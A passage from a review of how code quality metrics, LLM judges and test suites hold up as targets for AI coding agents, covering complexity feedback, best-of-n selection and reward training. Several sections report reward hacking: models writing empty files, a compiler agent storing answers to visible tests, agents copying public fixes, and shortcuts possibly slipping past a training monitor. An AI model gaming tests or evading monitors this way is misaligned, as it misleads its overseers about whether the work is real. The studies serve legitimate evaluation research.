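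People also disagreed often, so a model judge that matched developers 70% of the time in chat would do about as well as a group of people. The human figures come from only 30 pairs and could easily be off by ten points or more. The gap between model judges and people is clearest for completions.

Mittal and colleagues also found that, for completions, judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear. In chat, judges gave more weight to explanations and less to details specific to the developer's problem. A developer's choice is only a proxy for quality, because someone may pick a completion in seconds and find a fault in it the next day, so a judge that gives more weight to working code might sometimes make the better choice.

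People agree more about some qualities than others. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had people rate written summaries of code and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python when people rated whether a summary covered what the code did, but 0.58 and 0.57 when they rated conciseness. Low agreement between a judge and one person about conciseness may therefore be due as much to that person's individual opinion as to errors by the judge.

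### Narrow questions and running the code

The case for judges is stronger when they don't have to decide what good code is. In SWE Atlas, experts write a list of criteria for each task. The judge sees the task, the lines a patch adds and removes, and a criterion, such as whether the patch replaces a particular internal call with one from a new package. It answers yes or no and is told not to consider whether the change is a good idea, since the expert has already decided that.

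Scale Labs reports that this kind of grading catches problems that tests miss, including dead code and calls that an agent failed to update. An expert's criterion can also give the judge information that isn't in the patch. For example, if the rubric names an existing function that the patch should use, the judge can easily check whether the patch calls it.

Judging code with narrow questions can still produce wrong scores. If a criterion states that a patch does not add unsafe code, the SWE Atlas judge must answer "yes" when the patch does add it, and a separate program then reverses the score. A model could easily give the opposite answer by mistake. The rubric also covers only what the expert thought of, so a judge may pass a patch with an obvious flaw that no criterion mentions.

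For correctness, letting the judge run the code should help more than improving its prompt. `strips_needed(4, 3)` returns 0 regardless of the comment above the function. Mozilla's bug-finding agents became much more useful once they had to trigger each suspected bug. But neither Moon and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues let their judges run code, so their results can't show how much of the bias this would remove.

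Running code helps little in judging its readability and design. Access to the whole repository should help more, because a judge could look for duplicated functions and infer the project's conventions without an expert listing them. But the judge would also read the README, comments and commit messages, which could contain the kind of claims that misled judges in these experiments.

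## What happens when agents are steered or trained by a quality metric

A team can use a quality metric to influence code as well as to judge it. The team can ask an agent for simple code, show the agent complexity scores while it works, generate several versions and keep the one with the best score, or train a model to score well. These methods are listed roughly in order of increasing optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a method favours high-scoring code, whether or not that code is better.

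### Asking for quality

An instruction is the mildest kind of pressure, because nothing checks whether the agent has followed it. Its effects varied a lot in the experiments described earlier. On SlopCodeBench, one prompt cut GPT-5.5's erosion (the share of complexity in highly complex functions) by more than half, but Kadam's quality instruction increased analyser issues in every model's code, by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines.

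Kadam's review also describes instructions that improved one quality but harmed another. Telling a model to act as a developer who follows best practices for maintainability reduced complexity and code smells, but slightly lowered correctness. Giving a model worked examples did the reverse. Some security prompts only replaced one kind of vulnerability with another. RACE is a benchmark whose tasks state requirements such as naming rules. Almost every model scored close to zero on it when the code had to be correct and meet five requirements at once.

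Repeated vague requests to improve code can do harm. In one study that Kadam cites, GPT-4o repeatedly "improved" ten initially secure programs, and critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6% after five rounds. Giving the agent measurements might help it identify what needs fixing.

### Complexity scores as feedback

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested what agents do when they see measurements of their own code during a task. After each code change, a tool measured the changed functions and added a short report to the model's next input. The complexity report listed every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and included a request to bring it under the limit. The coverage report listed changed functions with new or edited lines that the agent's own tests did not run, and set a target of zero such lines.

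The experiment had five arms:

| Arm | What the agent received after changing code |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Reminder | General advice on readable and testable code |
| Complexity | The same advice and the complexity report |
| Coverage | The same advice and the coverage report |
| Combined | The same advice and both reports |

The reminder arm shows how much of any improvement comes from mentioning quality again and again, without measuring anything.

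Four models worked on three benchmarks. In Commit0, agents rebuild Python libraries from their specifications. In SWE-EVO, they update existing projects to the next release. The third benchmark was SlopCodeBench. The complexity report reduced erosion for every model on Commit0 and SlopCodeBench:

| Model | SlopCodeBench: erosion with the reminder | Change with the complexity report | Commit0: erosion with the reminder | Change with the complexity report |
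|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | 0.251 | −0.123 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | 0.231 | −0.120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | 0.122 | −0.070 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.311 | −0.266 |

On SlopCodeBench, almost no erosion remained. On SWE-EVO, the effect was far smaller because most of the code already existed, and it was statistically clear for only two of the four models.

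The reminder alone had a large effect on SlopCodeBench, lowering erosion by 0.133 to 0.383. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it produced nearly all of the reduction, leaving little erosion for the complexity report to remove. The other three models needed the report's measurements to get the full reduction. By the end of their SlopCodeBench runs, agents had brought 94% to 97% of the functions named in complexity reports under the complexity limit. With only the reminder, they did this for 4% to 18% of the overly complex functions they edited.

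The team, which includes Chapados and Gagné of Nera Software and Dziri of Cohere Labs, was testing its own measuring tool. But it chose the main comparisons before seeing the results, hid the correctness tests from the agents, and labelled which analyses it added later.

### Simpler logic or smaller functions

Splitting a function can lower erosion to zero without removing any branches, as in the earlier example of a function that processes a picture. Chapados and colleagues therefore recalculated erosion, treating every function called from only one place as part of its caller. On Commit0, 3% to 46% of the reduction in erosion remained, depending on the model and on whether the agent had received one report or both. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna.

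Most of the improvement in the score came from moving code into new functions. Some of those moves were probably worthwhile. In an informal review of the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM, 17 split the code into named parts that a programmer could test separately. The recalculation undoes good splits as well as pointless ones, including splits made by a library's original developers, so the remaining percentage does not measure how much of the improvement was real.

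The number of branches in the whole program is harder to lower by rearranging code. On SlopCodeBench it fell by 14% to 21% for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, so these agents did simplify some of their logic. On Commit0 it fell by 16% for Luna but hardly changed for DeepSeek and GLM.

None of these figures measures whether the next change would be easier. SlopCodeBench offers a partial test, because its agents had to keep extending their own code. When agents received complexity reports, their code had almost no erosion throughout, yet they passed about the same share of the last checkpoint's hidden tests as agents that received only reminders. Chapados and colleagues suggest that the programs were too small for structure to matter much. They may be right, but testing this would require an experiment on larger programs.

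### Side effects of the feedback

On SlopCodeBench, coverage reports made the structure of the code worse when agents didn't also receive complexity reports. These agents produced more erosion than agents with only the reminder, by 0.067 for DeepSeek, 0.056 for GLM and 0.108 for Luna. The cause is unclear. When agents received both reports, erosion fell about as much as with the complexity report alone.

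The coverage reports led agents to test more of their code. On SlopCodeBench, agents later raised coverage for 38% to 95% of the poorly covered functions they edited, compared with 10% to 49% when they got only the reminder. But the programs were no more correct. The share of hidden tests they passed differed by an average of 0.1 percentage points on SlopCodeBench and 0.6 on Commit0, well within the margin of error.

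Complexity feedback had no detectable effect on correctness for any model on any benchmark, with or without coverage feedback. The evidence for a small drop in correctness comes from the combined reports on SlopCodeBench, where the share of hidden tests passed averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than with the reminder (95% interval from 3.6 points lower to 0.1 higher). With the complexity report alone, the share was 0.3 points higher.

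Two further analyses make the loss look more likely to be real. In one, Chapados and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to the results of all four language models and found an odds ratio of 0.82 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.96). If a program passes 75% of its tests with the reminder, its odds are 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.82 gives 2.46 to 1, or a pass rate of about 71%.

The other analysis dealt with runs that had produced no usable result. Leaving them out could hide harm if the feedback had caused some of the failures. Counting missing results as zero raised the average loss from 1.7 to 4.0 points. Under a less extreme assumption, the loss was 2.3 points, and both intervals excluded zero.

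The averages for Commit0 and SWE-EVO rose instead, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, though these gains could also be chance. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to expect a large general loss. It can't rule out a loss of six points or more for particular models, which would be a lot to lose in exchange for shorter functions.

### Keeping the best of several versions

Best-of-n selection generates n solutions and keeps the one that scores highest. Kadam's version discards solutions that fail the example tests in the task description, then ranks the rest by their analyser findings, giving more weight to serious ones. The model is not given these scores.

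Kadam used this simple method as the baseline for other techniques. Many published techniques call the model several times, but their developers compare them with a single attempt. A technique that sends an analyser's warnings back to the model three times uses four calls and might do better only because it had four chances, so the fair comparison is with the best of four independent attempts.

One of the techniques was an analyser loop. It showed the model up to three warnings per round and kept a revision only if the warnings decreased and the code still passed the example tests. With a budget of four calls each, the techniques had these results on Gemma 4 31B, an open model:

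| Technique | Analyser issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (one call) | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.21 |
| Model revises after a separate review | 23.1 | 8.8 | 4.16 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |

The analyser loop mainly improved the number that it used as feedback. On all four models in the main experiment, it left 7.5 to 10.5 fewer issues per thousand lines than best-of-four (first column). But an LLM judge rated its code lower than best-of-four's on every model, and its complexity was usually no better.

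The judge's verdict needs some caution because judges can easily be misled, and this one, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the four models under test. It rated the loop's code above a single attempt on three of the models. Kadam and a second rater also scored a sample of the code by hand, and their ratings did not clearly separate any technique from best-of-four. The evidence that the loop was no better than best-of-four at equal cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was worse.

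The security results show the same pattern without relying on a judge. Removing the analyser's warnings did not make the programs harder to break into. With gpt-oss-120b, another open model, the analyser found a security issue in 16% of the loop's solutions and 38% of best-of-four's. But on BaxBench, which tests finished programs by attacking them, 30.5% of the loop's programs worked and resisted every attack, compared with 34.0% of best-of-four's.

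The loop also seemed to reduce correctness, even though it kept only revisions that passed the example tests. Gemma 4 31B's score on HumanEval+, an older benchmark of short functions, fell from 96.1% with a single attempt to 86.1% with the loop. But on programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique measurably changed correctness. Kadam therefore attributes much of the loss to HumanEval+, which is probably in the training data, because revising a memorized correct solution has little benefit.

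On both Gemma models, best-of-n passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples grew. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to pass the example tests, and these have more chances to be selected because ranking by warnings doesn't separate them from correct ones.

Best-of-n was still hard to beat. Kadam compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, chosen for their citations or the size of their reported gains. Of these, 51 beat a single attempt on the quality they were meant to improve, but only one was clearly better than best-of-n, and 22 were clearly worse. Even if none of the 66 were really better than best-of-n, one or two would look better by chance with 95% intervals (66 × 0.025 = 1.65).

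Few of the original studies in the review measured any quality beyond their target, so most could not have revealed side effects. The review is a single-author preprint. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts of 6,942 records, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. A second person checked a sample and agreed with 91% of the screening decisions, but with only 79% of the model's entries on whether a technique had helped or harmed a quality. Errors in the screening and the entries affect the counts of published results much more than the experiments, which took new measurements of the techniques.

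### Training on a quality score

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's attempts a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training can turn a trick that appears in one attempt in a thousand into the model's usual answer, whereas selection is limited to what the model already produces. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

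Kadam describes REAL, a method Yao and colleagues developed to train a model to write secure and maintainable code. They used program analysis to score both qualities. When they rewarded only these scores, the model wrote empty code or nothing but comments, so they combined the scores with a reward for correctness.

How a developer combines the two matters. Suppose one score is the share of tests a program passes, and another, from 0 to 1, is its freedom from warnings. A developer could average the scores or multiply them:

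| Attempt | Tests | Freedom from warnings | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, with some warnings | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Serious attempt that fails | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Empty file | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the average, a working program earns more than an empty file, but an empty file earns more than a serious attempt that fails. On tasks that the model cannot yet solve, training would therefore teach it to submit empty files. The product removes this incentive, but gives every failed attempt the same reward, so the model learns nothing from those tasks.

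Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, studied this second problem. They trained two diffusion language models, which refine a whole program in several passes instead of writing it from start to finish. On difficult tasks nearly every attempt failed the tests, so a reward based on tests was almost always zero. The researchers tried other rewards that did not require running the code, including the score from the linter Pylint. One of the models, DiffuCoder, then solved these percentages of benchmark tasks:

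| Reward during training | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Answer contains code that a program can extract | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |

Here, a reward for quality alone produced more correct code than a reward for correctness did, so rewarding only quality doesn't always lead to empty programs. Pylint also reports likely bugs, such as undefined names, so its score is more closely related to correctness than a measure of style alone would be.

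But the large gain on HumanEval is weak evidence for Pylint in particular. A reward that checked only the format of the answer did nearly as well there, which suggests that training on tests had gone badly. Pylint's advantage on the other two benchmarks was less than one percentage point, and its benefits for the second model were smaller and less consistent.

Combining tests with analysis avoids the worst failures, but the gains can still be narrow. Kadam trained two Gemma models with a reward for solutions that passed tests and had no analyser findings. The trained models produced 6.3 and 6.7 fewer issues per thousand lines than the untrained versions, with best-of-four selection in both cases. They showed almost no clear improvement on measures outside the reward, such as complexity, the judge's score and resistance to attacks. REAL's evaluation used the same kinds of detector as its reward,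 so it doesn't test whether the gains extend further.

An analyser rewards a model for leaving code out, because every extra line can trigger a warning, but an LLM judge can reward it for adding code that looks thorough. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to build web pages, using several kinds of judge to provide the reward. When a judge assessed the code or screenshots of the page, the models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. A judge that saw how the page responded to clicks and typing produced better pages, and the length of the code stayed stable.

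### Visible tests as the target

Tests are the most common target for coding agents, and an agent can usually run at least some of them while it works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the visible test results overstate what the finished program can do. (This is a different team from the one that studied judges in *Bias in the Loop*.) The benchmark's 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Held-out tests then combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may require all three in one query.

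The benchmark's measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, so these results hardly distinguished one agent from another, but the held-out results varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and held-out results. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

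Gaps were also larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in code size. Size predicted the gap only loosely, with an R² of 0.21. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

Selecting programs by their visible test scores can discard the better one. In one run, an agent building a C compiler first produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. A later version only reproduced stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the held-out tests. The search program kept the later version because its visible score was higher.

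Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't use columns from a joined table. Much of the difference between visible and held-out scores comes from unfinished or poorly designed programs, with no sign that the agent was trying to exploit the tests, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it a "reward hacking gap".

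The held-out tests are also harder because they combine features, so even an agent that had never seen the visible tests would probably pass a larger share of the visible tests than of the held-out ones. The experiment did not include such an agent, so it does not show how much of the gap results from optimising for visible tests. It does show that passing every visible test can be a poor guide to whether a large program works.

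Giving agents more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task rose by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed. More time did not reliably narrow the gap either, and in several settings the gap grew as the agent kept working.

The researchers also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developers had used an established suite of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passed all of them. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all its failures, it accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The established suite contained only valid programs, so nothing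 had prompted the developers to fix this.

Even the 83.3% pass rate is probably too high, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the same established suite. The compiler passed about 249 held-out tests. If those include all 150 from that suite, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%.

### When the process matters as well as the result

Held-out tests can reveal stored answers, but not every shortcut. Tasks for training coding agents often come from real pull requests whose fixes are already public. An agent that finds and copies the fix will pass any reasonable test without solving the problem.

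In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team looked for such behaviour in the record of a model's actions in each attempt. In an environment where the team had already closed some known loopholes, attempts that interfered with the tests succeeded less often than average. But the model retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. A reward based only on tests would therefore have encouraged the model to retrieve existing solutions.

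The team then trained a model with a monitor that checked each attempt for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. The following results are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed, but the monitor found a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, and the monitor found no shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

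The model trained without the monitor had the higher pass rate but relied far more on shortcuts, so anyone choosing by pass rate would have picked it.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table, because the same monitor was used to shape the reward and measure the result. The model may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may have learned to take ones the monitor doesn't detect. The team regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A second monitor not used in training could help show which explanation is right. More held-out tests wouldn't help, because a copied fix would pass them too.

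## How to test whether an indicator tracks quality

A company that picks agent-built libraries by their analyser warnings assumes that those with fewer warnings will be cheaper to maintain. It can check this against a criterion measure, but the wrong sample can make a good indicator look useless, and an indicator that only reflects project size can seem to track quality.

### The procedure

1. Name the decision. The indicator has to separate the options that somebody actually chooses between. A company comparing five image libraries gains nothing from an indicator that only separates all five from abandoned student projects.
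2. Choose a criterion measure. The main options differ in delay, cost and bias.
3. Sample from the population where people will use the indicator. For somebody choosing libraries in late 2026, that includes agent-built ones with few users.
4. Control for size, language and age, which can affect both the indicator and the criterion.
5. Measure discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the indicator ranks better code above worse code. Calibration is how closely the risk that people infer from a score matches the risk they actually face.
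6. Repeat the test under optimisation pressure. Tell agents to raise the indicator, then check whether the criterion improves too. Complexity feedback failed this check on SlopCodeBench, where it removed nearly all erosion but did not help agents pass more tests.

Researchers can easily overestimate their sample size by treating tasks from the same project as independent. In Chapados and colleagues' experiment on complexity feedback, the 35 SWE-EVO tasks came from only six projects. Seven of eight estimated effects on erosion were statistically clear when the researchers treated every task as independent, but only four were when they grouped the tasks by project.

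### Criterion measures compared

| Criterion | Delay | Cost | Main sources of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' decisions | Days | Low from project records, high if researchers recruit maintainers | Maintainers disagree, and they can see the indicator |
| Later defects | Months or years | Low where users report them | Popular software gets more reports |
| Reverts and code survival | Hours to months | Low | People delete good code when plans change and keep bad code that nobody reads |
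| Exploitability | Hours, once the attacks exist | High, because somebody must write the attacks | A failed attack does not prove that code is secure |
| Time or cost of the next change | Hours in an experiment, months in practice | High with people, lower with agents | The result depends on the change and on who makes it |

Maintainers' decisions to accept or reject patches are a risky criterion for testing surface indicators. If a maintainer accepts a patch partly because it looks polished, polish will correlate with acceptance even if it is unrelated to quality.

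Code survival is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 sessions with coding agents, in which 44% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits. The average combines very different sessions, since agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 41% of them and people wrote all of it in 23%. Users may also have discarded working code because they changed their minds about what they wanted.

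Attacks can reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. On BaxBench, according to Kadam, exploits succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly.

### Controlling for size

Suppose the company measures eight libraries and then times a similar change to each one. These numbers are invented:

| Library | Lines (thousands) | Warnings | Hours for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 | 4 |
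| B | 4 | 35 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 20 | 6 |
| E | 12 | 60 | 5 |
| F | 18 | 90 | 11 |
| G | 25 | 110 | 9 |
| H | 40 | 170 | 8 |

Rank correlation compares the order of the libraries on two measures, so a single huge value can't dominate the result. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

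where n is the number of libraries and d is the difference between a library's two ranks. Library B, for example, ranks fourth for warnings and first for hours, so its d is 3. The squared differences add up to 28, which gives ρ = 1 − 168/504 = 0.67. Libraries with more warnings do seem to take longer to change.

But larger libraries have more warnings and also take longer to change. The rank correlation of size with warnings is 0.81, and its correlation with hours is also 0.81. Partial correlation estimates what remains between warnings and hours once size is taken into account:

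(0.67 − 0.81 × 0.81) / √((1 − 0.81²)(1 − 0.81²)) ≈ 0.03

The warnings add almost nothing here, and the company could have predicted the hours better by counting lines. But eight libraries are far too few to be sure, since the 95% interval around 0.03 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.8. With 400 libraries, the interval would extend only about 0.1 in each direction. The company could control for language and age in the same way, or compare only libraries of similar age in the same language.

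### When nearly every project passes

A correlation weakens in a sample where one of the measures hardly varies, an effect called range restriction. Suppose an indicator has a correlation of 0.6 with quality across all projects. It then accounts for 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance in quality, and other factors account for the remaining 0.64. If agents bring every project to nearly the same level on the indicator, so that its standard deviation shrinks to a quarter of what it was, the variance it accounts for falls by a factor of 16, to 0.0225. The variance from other factors stays at 0.64, so the correlation drops to √(0.0225/0.6625), or about 0.18.

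This can happen without any Goodhart effect if large differences in the indicator have become rare, even though a given difference still goes with the same difference in quality.

Choosing between agent-built repositories by an indicator that almost all of them satisfy, such as a clear README, is barely better than choosing at random.

A sample can also restrict the range by design. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* concludes that CodeHealth, a commercial maintainability score from 1 to 10, is better than the number of lines at predicting when language models will break a program while refactoring it. But every program in the sample had between 60 and 120 lines, which was a sensible way to control for size but left too little variation in length for it to predict much. The result therefore doesn't show that CodeHealth would beat a line count in ordinary repositories.

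### Discrimination and calibration

The same experiment shows that a clear statistical difference can be of little use for individual decisions. Five mid-sized language models each refactored 5,000 Python programs from programming contests, and the researchers reran the programs' tests. The models' breakage rate was 8.6 to 15.1 percentage points lower for programs that CodeHealth rates as healthy (9 or above).

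The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure of discrimination. It is the probability that an indicator ranks a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing scores 0.5. Models that combined CodeHealth, length and perplexity to predict which refactorings would fail had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.57. A researcher with thousands of programs can detect a small difference in average risk, but someone using these models to judge a single file would do only slightly better than guessing.

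The level of risk behind a "healthy" rating also varied with the language model. Qwen3-Coder broke 19% of the healthy programs and Granite 4.0 broke 54%, while the agent Claude Code broke about 4%. Neither Claude Code nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own broke significantly more unhealthy programs than healthy ones, although the researchers tested them on only 1,000 programs. Claude Code also made mostly cosmetic changes, which are unlikely to break anything. Two of the four researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the metric.

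### Disagreement among reviewers

If the criterion is a human rating, disagreement among reviewers limits how strongly any indicator can correlate with it, a limit called the noise ceiling. Suppose each rating is the code's true quality plus an independent error, and two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.5. Half the variance in a single rating is then error, so even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with one reviewer's ratings at only √0.5, or about 0.71.

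Averaging several reviewers' ratings raises the ceiling on an indicator's correlation with them, because the reviewers' errors partly cancel out. If one reviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of (4 × 0.5)/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8, which raises the ceiling from √0.5, or 0.71, to √0.8, or 0.89. A correlation of 0.6 should therefore be compared with 0.71 for one reviewer or 0.89 for four, not with 1. METR made a similar adjustment by having maintainers review human patches too.

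An automated metric can agree with a group of experts better than a typical member of the group does. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* cites earlier work that found this for CodeHealth and ratings of maintainability. This can happen because one expert's ratings include that person's own errors, while a metric applies the same rules every time. But if the experts and the metric both overrate neat code, their agreement will exaggerate how well the metric tracks quality.

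### Developers extending AI-assisted code

Researchers can test maintainability directly by giving code to a developer who didn't write it and timing the next change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI*, a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java application for finding recipes, about half of them with an AI assistant such as GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. In the second phase, 75 new developers each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI.

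| Second phase | Original code written with AI | Original code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean CodeHealth afterwards | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage afterwards | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in median time ran from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The effect size implies that if we picked one developer from each group at random, the one with AI-assisted code would have been faster about 54% of the time.

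The experiment found no sign that AI assistance had made the code harder to change, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 developers in the second phase. With 75 developers, they had a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and a 17% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2.

The times were also imprecise. Nearly half the participants took breaks, so the researchers mostly replaced the recorded times with the participants' own estimates, to the nearest half hour. Developers can misjudge how long work takes. In an early METR trial that Bhati cites, 16 experienced developers expected AI tools to speed them up but took 19% longer when they used the tools.

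Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase finished it. If people gave up more often on code that was hard to change, the results would understate the difficulty. The similar sizes of the two groups don't suggest that this happened more with AI-assisted code.

The quality measures had a restricted range. Most of the final programs had about 70% test coverage, and their CodeHealth scores ran only from 8.07 to about 8.9. Borg and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem and made CodeHealth more sensitive, for example by counting a method as complex at a cyclomatic complexity of 4 instead of 9. But they averaged the score over the whole application, including files nobody had edited, which made differences harder to see.

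Participants in the first phase chose whether to use AI, so the two sets of original solutions also came from different kinds of developer, with more Java beginners among the AI users. In a second analysis, the researchers adjusted for skill and experience with AI and again found no clear effect on time. The results did suggest a gain of about 0.1 points in CodeHealth when a habitual AI user had written the original code with an assistant.

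The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and a developer guided the work on each solution. Its results therefore provide little evidence about code that an agent wrote largely unsupervised.

### Agents extending agents' code

Recruiting developers is slow, so newer studies have agents make the next change. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks of real repository work. For each task, they emptied the functions that the original fix had changed and had an agent write them again from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the existing tests without already solving the benchmark task. The same model then attempted the task twice, once starting from its own code and once from the human original.

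Testing four models on four benchmarks gave 16 comparisons. In 12 of these, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent code. They solved more in three and the same number in one. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Averaged across models, the drop was 4.1 percentage points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. Single comparisons can be misleading, because each model attempted each task only once per condition and one benchmark had just 16 tasks on which all four models could be compared.

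Patel and colleagues then looked at 405 cases in which only one of the two attempts had succeeded. Structural metrics of the starting code did not predict which attempt succeeded. The odds ratios for cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, volume and length were all between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no association. But some of the intervals around these ratios were wide. The interval for cyclomatic complexity ran from 0.53 to 1.61, so a substantial effect in either direction is still possible.

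Changes in how functions checked their inputs or handled errors, such as returning an empty value where the human code raised an error, were a better predictor. If the agent's version contained such a change, the odds that the successful attempt was the one built on human code were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). All the predictors together still explained little of the outcome. A language model that examined the failures on agent code linked only about a fifth of them to one of these changes.

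These results may partly reflect correctness rather than maintainability. If the agent's function handles an error differently and the existing tests don't catch the difference, the next change can fail because the function was already subtly wrong. The human code is also public, so the models may have extended it more easily because it was in their training data.

*Needle in the Repo* (2026) checks directly whether an agent's edit keeps a repository maintainable, without using a follow-up change. The average system passed 36.2% of its cases and the best passed 57.1%, so range restriction is not yet a problem. Its results depend on which maintainability problems its designers chose to test.

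### Cleaning code and measuring the agent's work

A researcher can also change the indicator deliberately and see whether the criterion changes too. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made two versions of each of six repositories that behaved the same but differed in their number of warnings from the analyser SonarQube. For three repositories, agents worsened clean code by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into larger ones. For the other three, agents fixed warnings in existing code. The messier versions had about 4 to 45 times as many warnings per thousand lines as the cleaner ones.

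Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, making 660 attempts. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

A very large difference in warnings made a fairly small difference to the agent's work and no detectable difference to its pass rate. However, pass rates were above 90%, so cleaner code had little room to improve them.

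The reduction in tokens also varied widely between tasks. Outside six simple control tasks, the agent read fewer tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11, with differences from −47% to +44%. Among identical attempts at the same task, the one that used the most tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest. In the control tasks, where cleanliness should have made no difference, the agent read 3.8% more tokens on the cleaner code. A 7.1% reduction is therefore not far above the noise.

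Most of the saving came from tasks that required changes in several modules, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens on clean code. In tasks centred on one very complex function or class, it read 1.8% more. Two cases suggest why:

- In a library for Java bytecode, the cleanup replaced two functions, each several hundred lines long, with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper, and read 35% fewer tokens.
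- In Genie, a system for running data jobs, the cleanup added helpers around the central logic but left that logic as it was. The agent had more places to look and read 8% more tokens.

Comments could have skewed the comparison, because one cleaner repository had 8,205 more comment lines than its messier version. When Trivedi and Schmitt removed most of this imbalance, the difference in tokens for that repository changed from +1.2% to −18.0%. They made many of the edits by hand and the measurements were noisy, so they do not conclude that they had underestimated the benefit of clean code.

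Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, and they chose the repositories and wrote the tasks themselves. They tested only one agent with one model. Each task was a single change, so small savings might add up or disappear over a year of work.

### Should code suit human or agent readers?

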